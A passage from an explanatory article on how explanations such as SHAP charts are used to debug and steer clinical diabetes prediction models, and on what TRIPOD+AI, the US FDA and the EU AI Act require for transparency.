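These examples support using explanations for debugging, which Ghassemi and colleagues also accept. But this mostly helps developers and auditors, who can look at thousands of predictions and have time to investigate a strange one. The clinicians in the *JAMA* experiment also saw the shortcut, one patient at a time, and seeing it didn't help them. Someone also has to recognise the fault, which is harder when the model relies on a count of HbA1c tests, which can look like a sensible predictor of diabetes, than when it relies on a priest's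 visit, which is obviously not a cause of death.

Clinicians can help debug diabetes models. *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (2024) reports three studies with 174 healthcare experts, who used explanations to improve a model trained on the Pima data. In the version described in *EXMOS* (2024), experts can remove features, limit their values to a range and retrain the model. For example, setting a lower limit above zero for insulin would remove the many women whose missing insulin values are stored as zeros. The system in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) can also correct such problems automatically and shows users how much each one affects the model.

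Expert corrections can also introduce errors. *EXMOS* gives the example of an expert who removes diastolic blood pressure because they think it isn't important for predicting diabetes. Trials of blood-pressure drugs suggest that blood pressure does affect diabetes risk. Only validation on new patients can show whether a correction has improved the model.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

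TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is the main guideline for reporting prediction models that use regression or machine learning. Researchers use its 27 items to describe their data, how they built the model, how well it performs and what it is for. A companion tool, PROBAST+AI, helps readers judge a study's risk of bias. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) observe in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* that both focus on complete methods and bias, not on how to explain a model. They also write that item 12e of TRIPOD+AI requires "transparent explanation", but that item is about measuring the model's performance, including discrimination, calibration and clinical utility. TRIPOD+AI therefore doesn't require a SHAP chart, and including one isn't enough to satisfy it.

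Zhang, Xu and Smith propose two more checks. Researchers would repeat the SHAP analysis on 1,000 bootstrap samples or with several random seeds, and reconsider a model whose top features keep changing rank. They would also reject a model that depends mainly on features with no plausible mechanism. The first check is useful for the reasons given in the section on repeated analyses. The second would catch a model that relies mainly on the priest's visit, but it could also reject models based on useful predictors that researchers can't yet explain, and accept models based on confounded predictors that seem plausible.

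Under a 2016 law in the United States, decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises developers to describe in plain language the program's logic, the data behind it and the results of its validation. A SHAP chart can be part of that description but probably isn't enough alone, because it leaves out the data and the validation and doesn't let a doctor recalculate the score, as they could by hand with a points score such as FINDRISC. The exemption covers only software for professionals, so a tool for patients, like the one Ngai and colleagues tested, would not qualify. If software fails a condition, the FDA can regulate it as a device,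 but the software isn't banned.

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Günther and colleagues describe the timetable as the EU revised it in 2026. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as some used for employment or credit decisions. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Those products would normally include diabetes software sold as a medical device.

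Article 13 will require these systems to be transparent enough for professional users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's capabilities and limits and give the information needed to interpret its output. A SHAP chart alone would probably not satisfy this, since doctors can easily misread a negative value for age. Günther and colleagues argue that their explanation cards could help, because each card states which conclusions the chart supports for a given patient. The technical standards that will define compliance in practice are still being developed.

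Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in some decisions that seriously affect them. It covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a patient couldn't normally use it to demand an explanation from a clinic whose diabetes software is high-risk only because it is a medical device. EU data protection law also requires some explanation of decisions made entirely by a machine, but that rule wouldn't normally apply when a doctor reviews the score and decides what to do.
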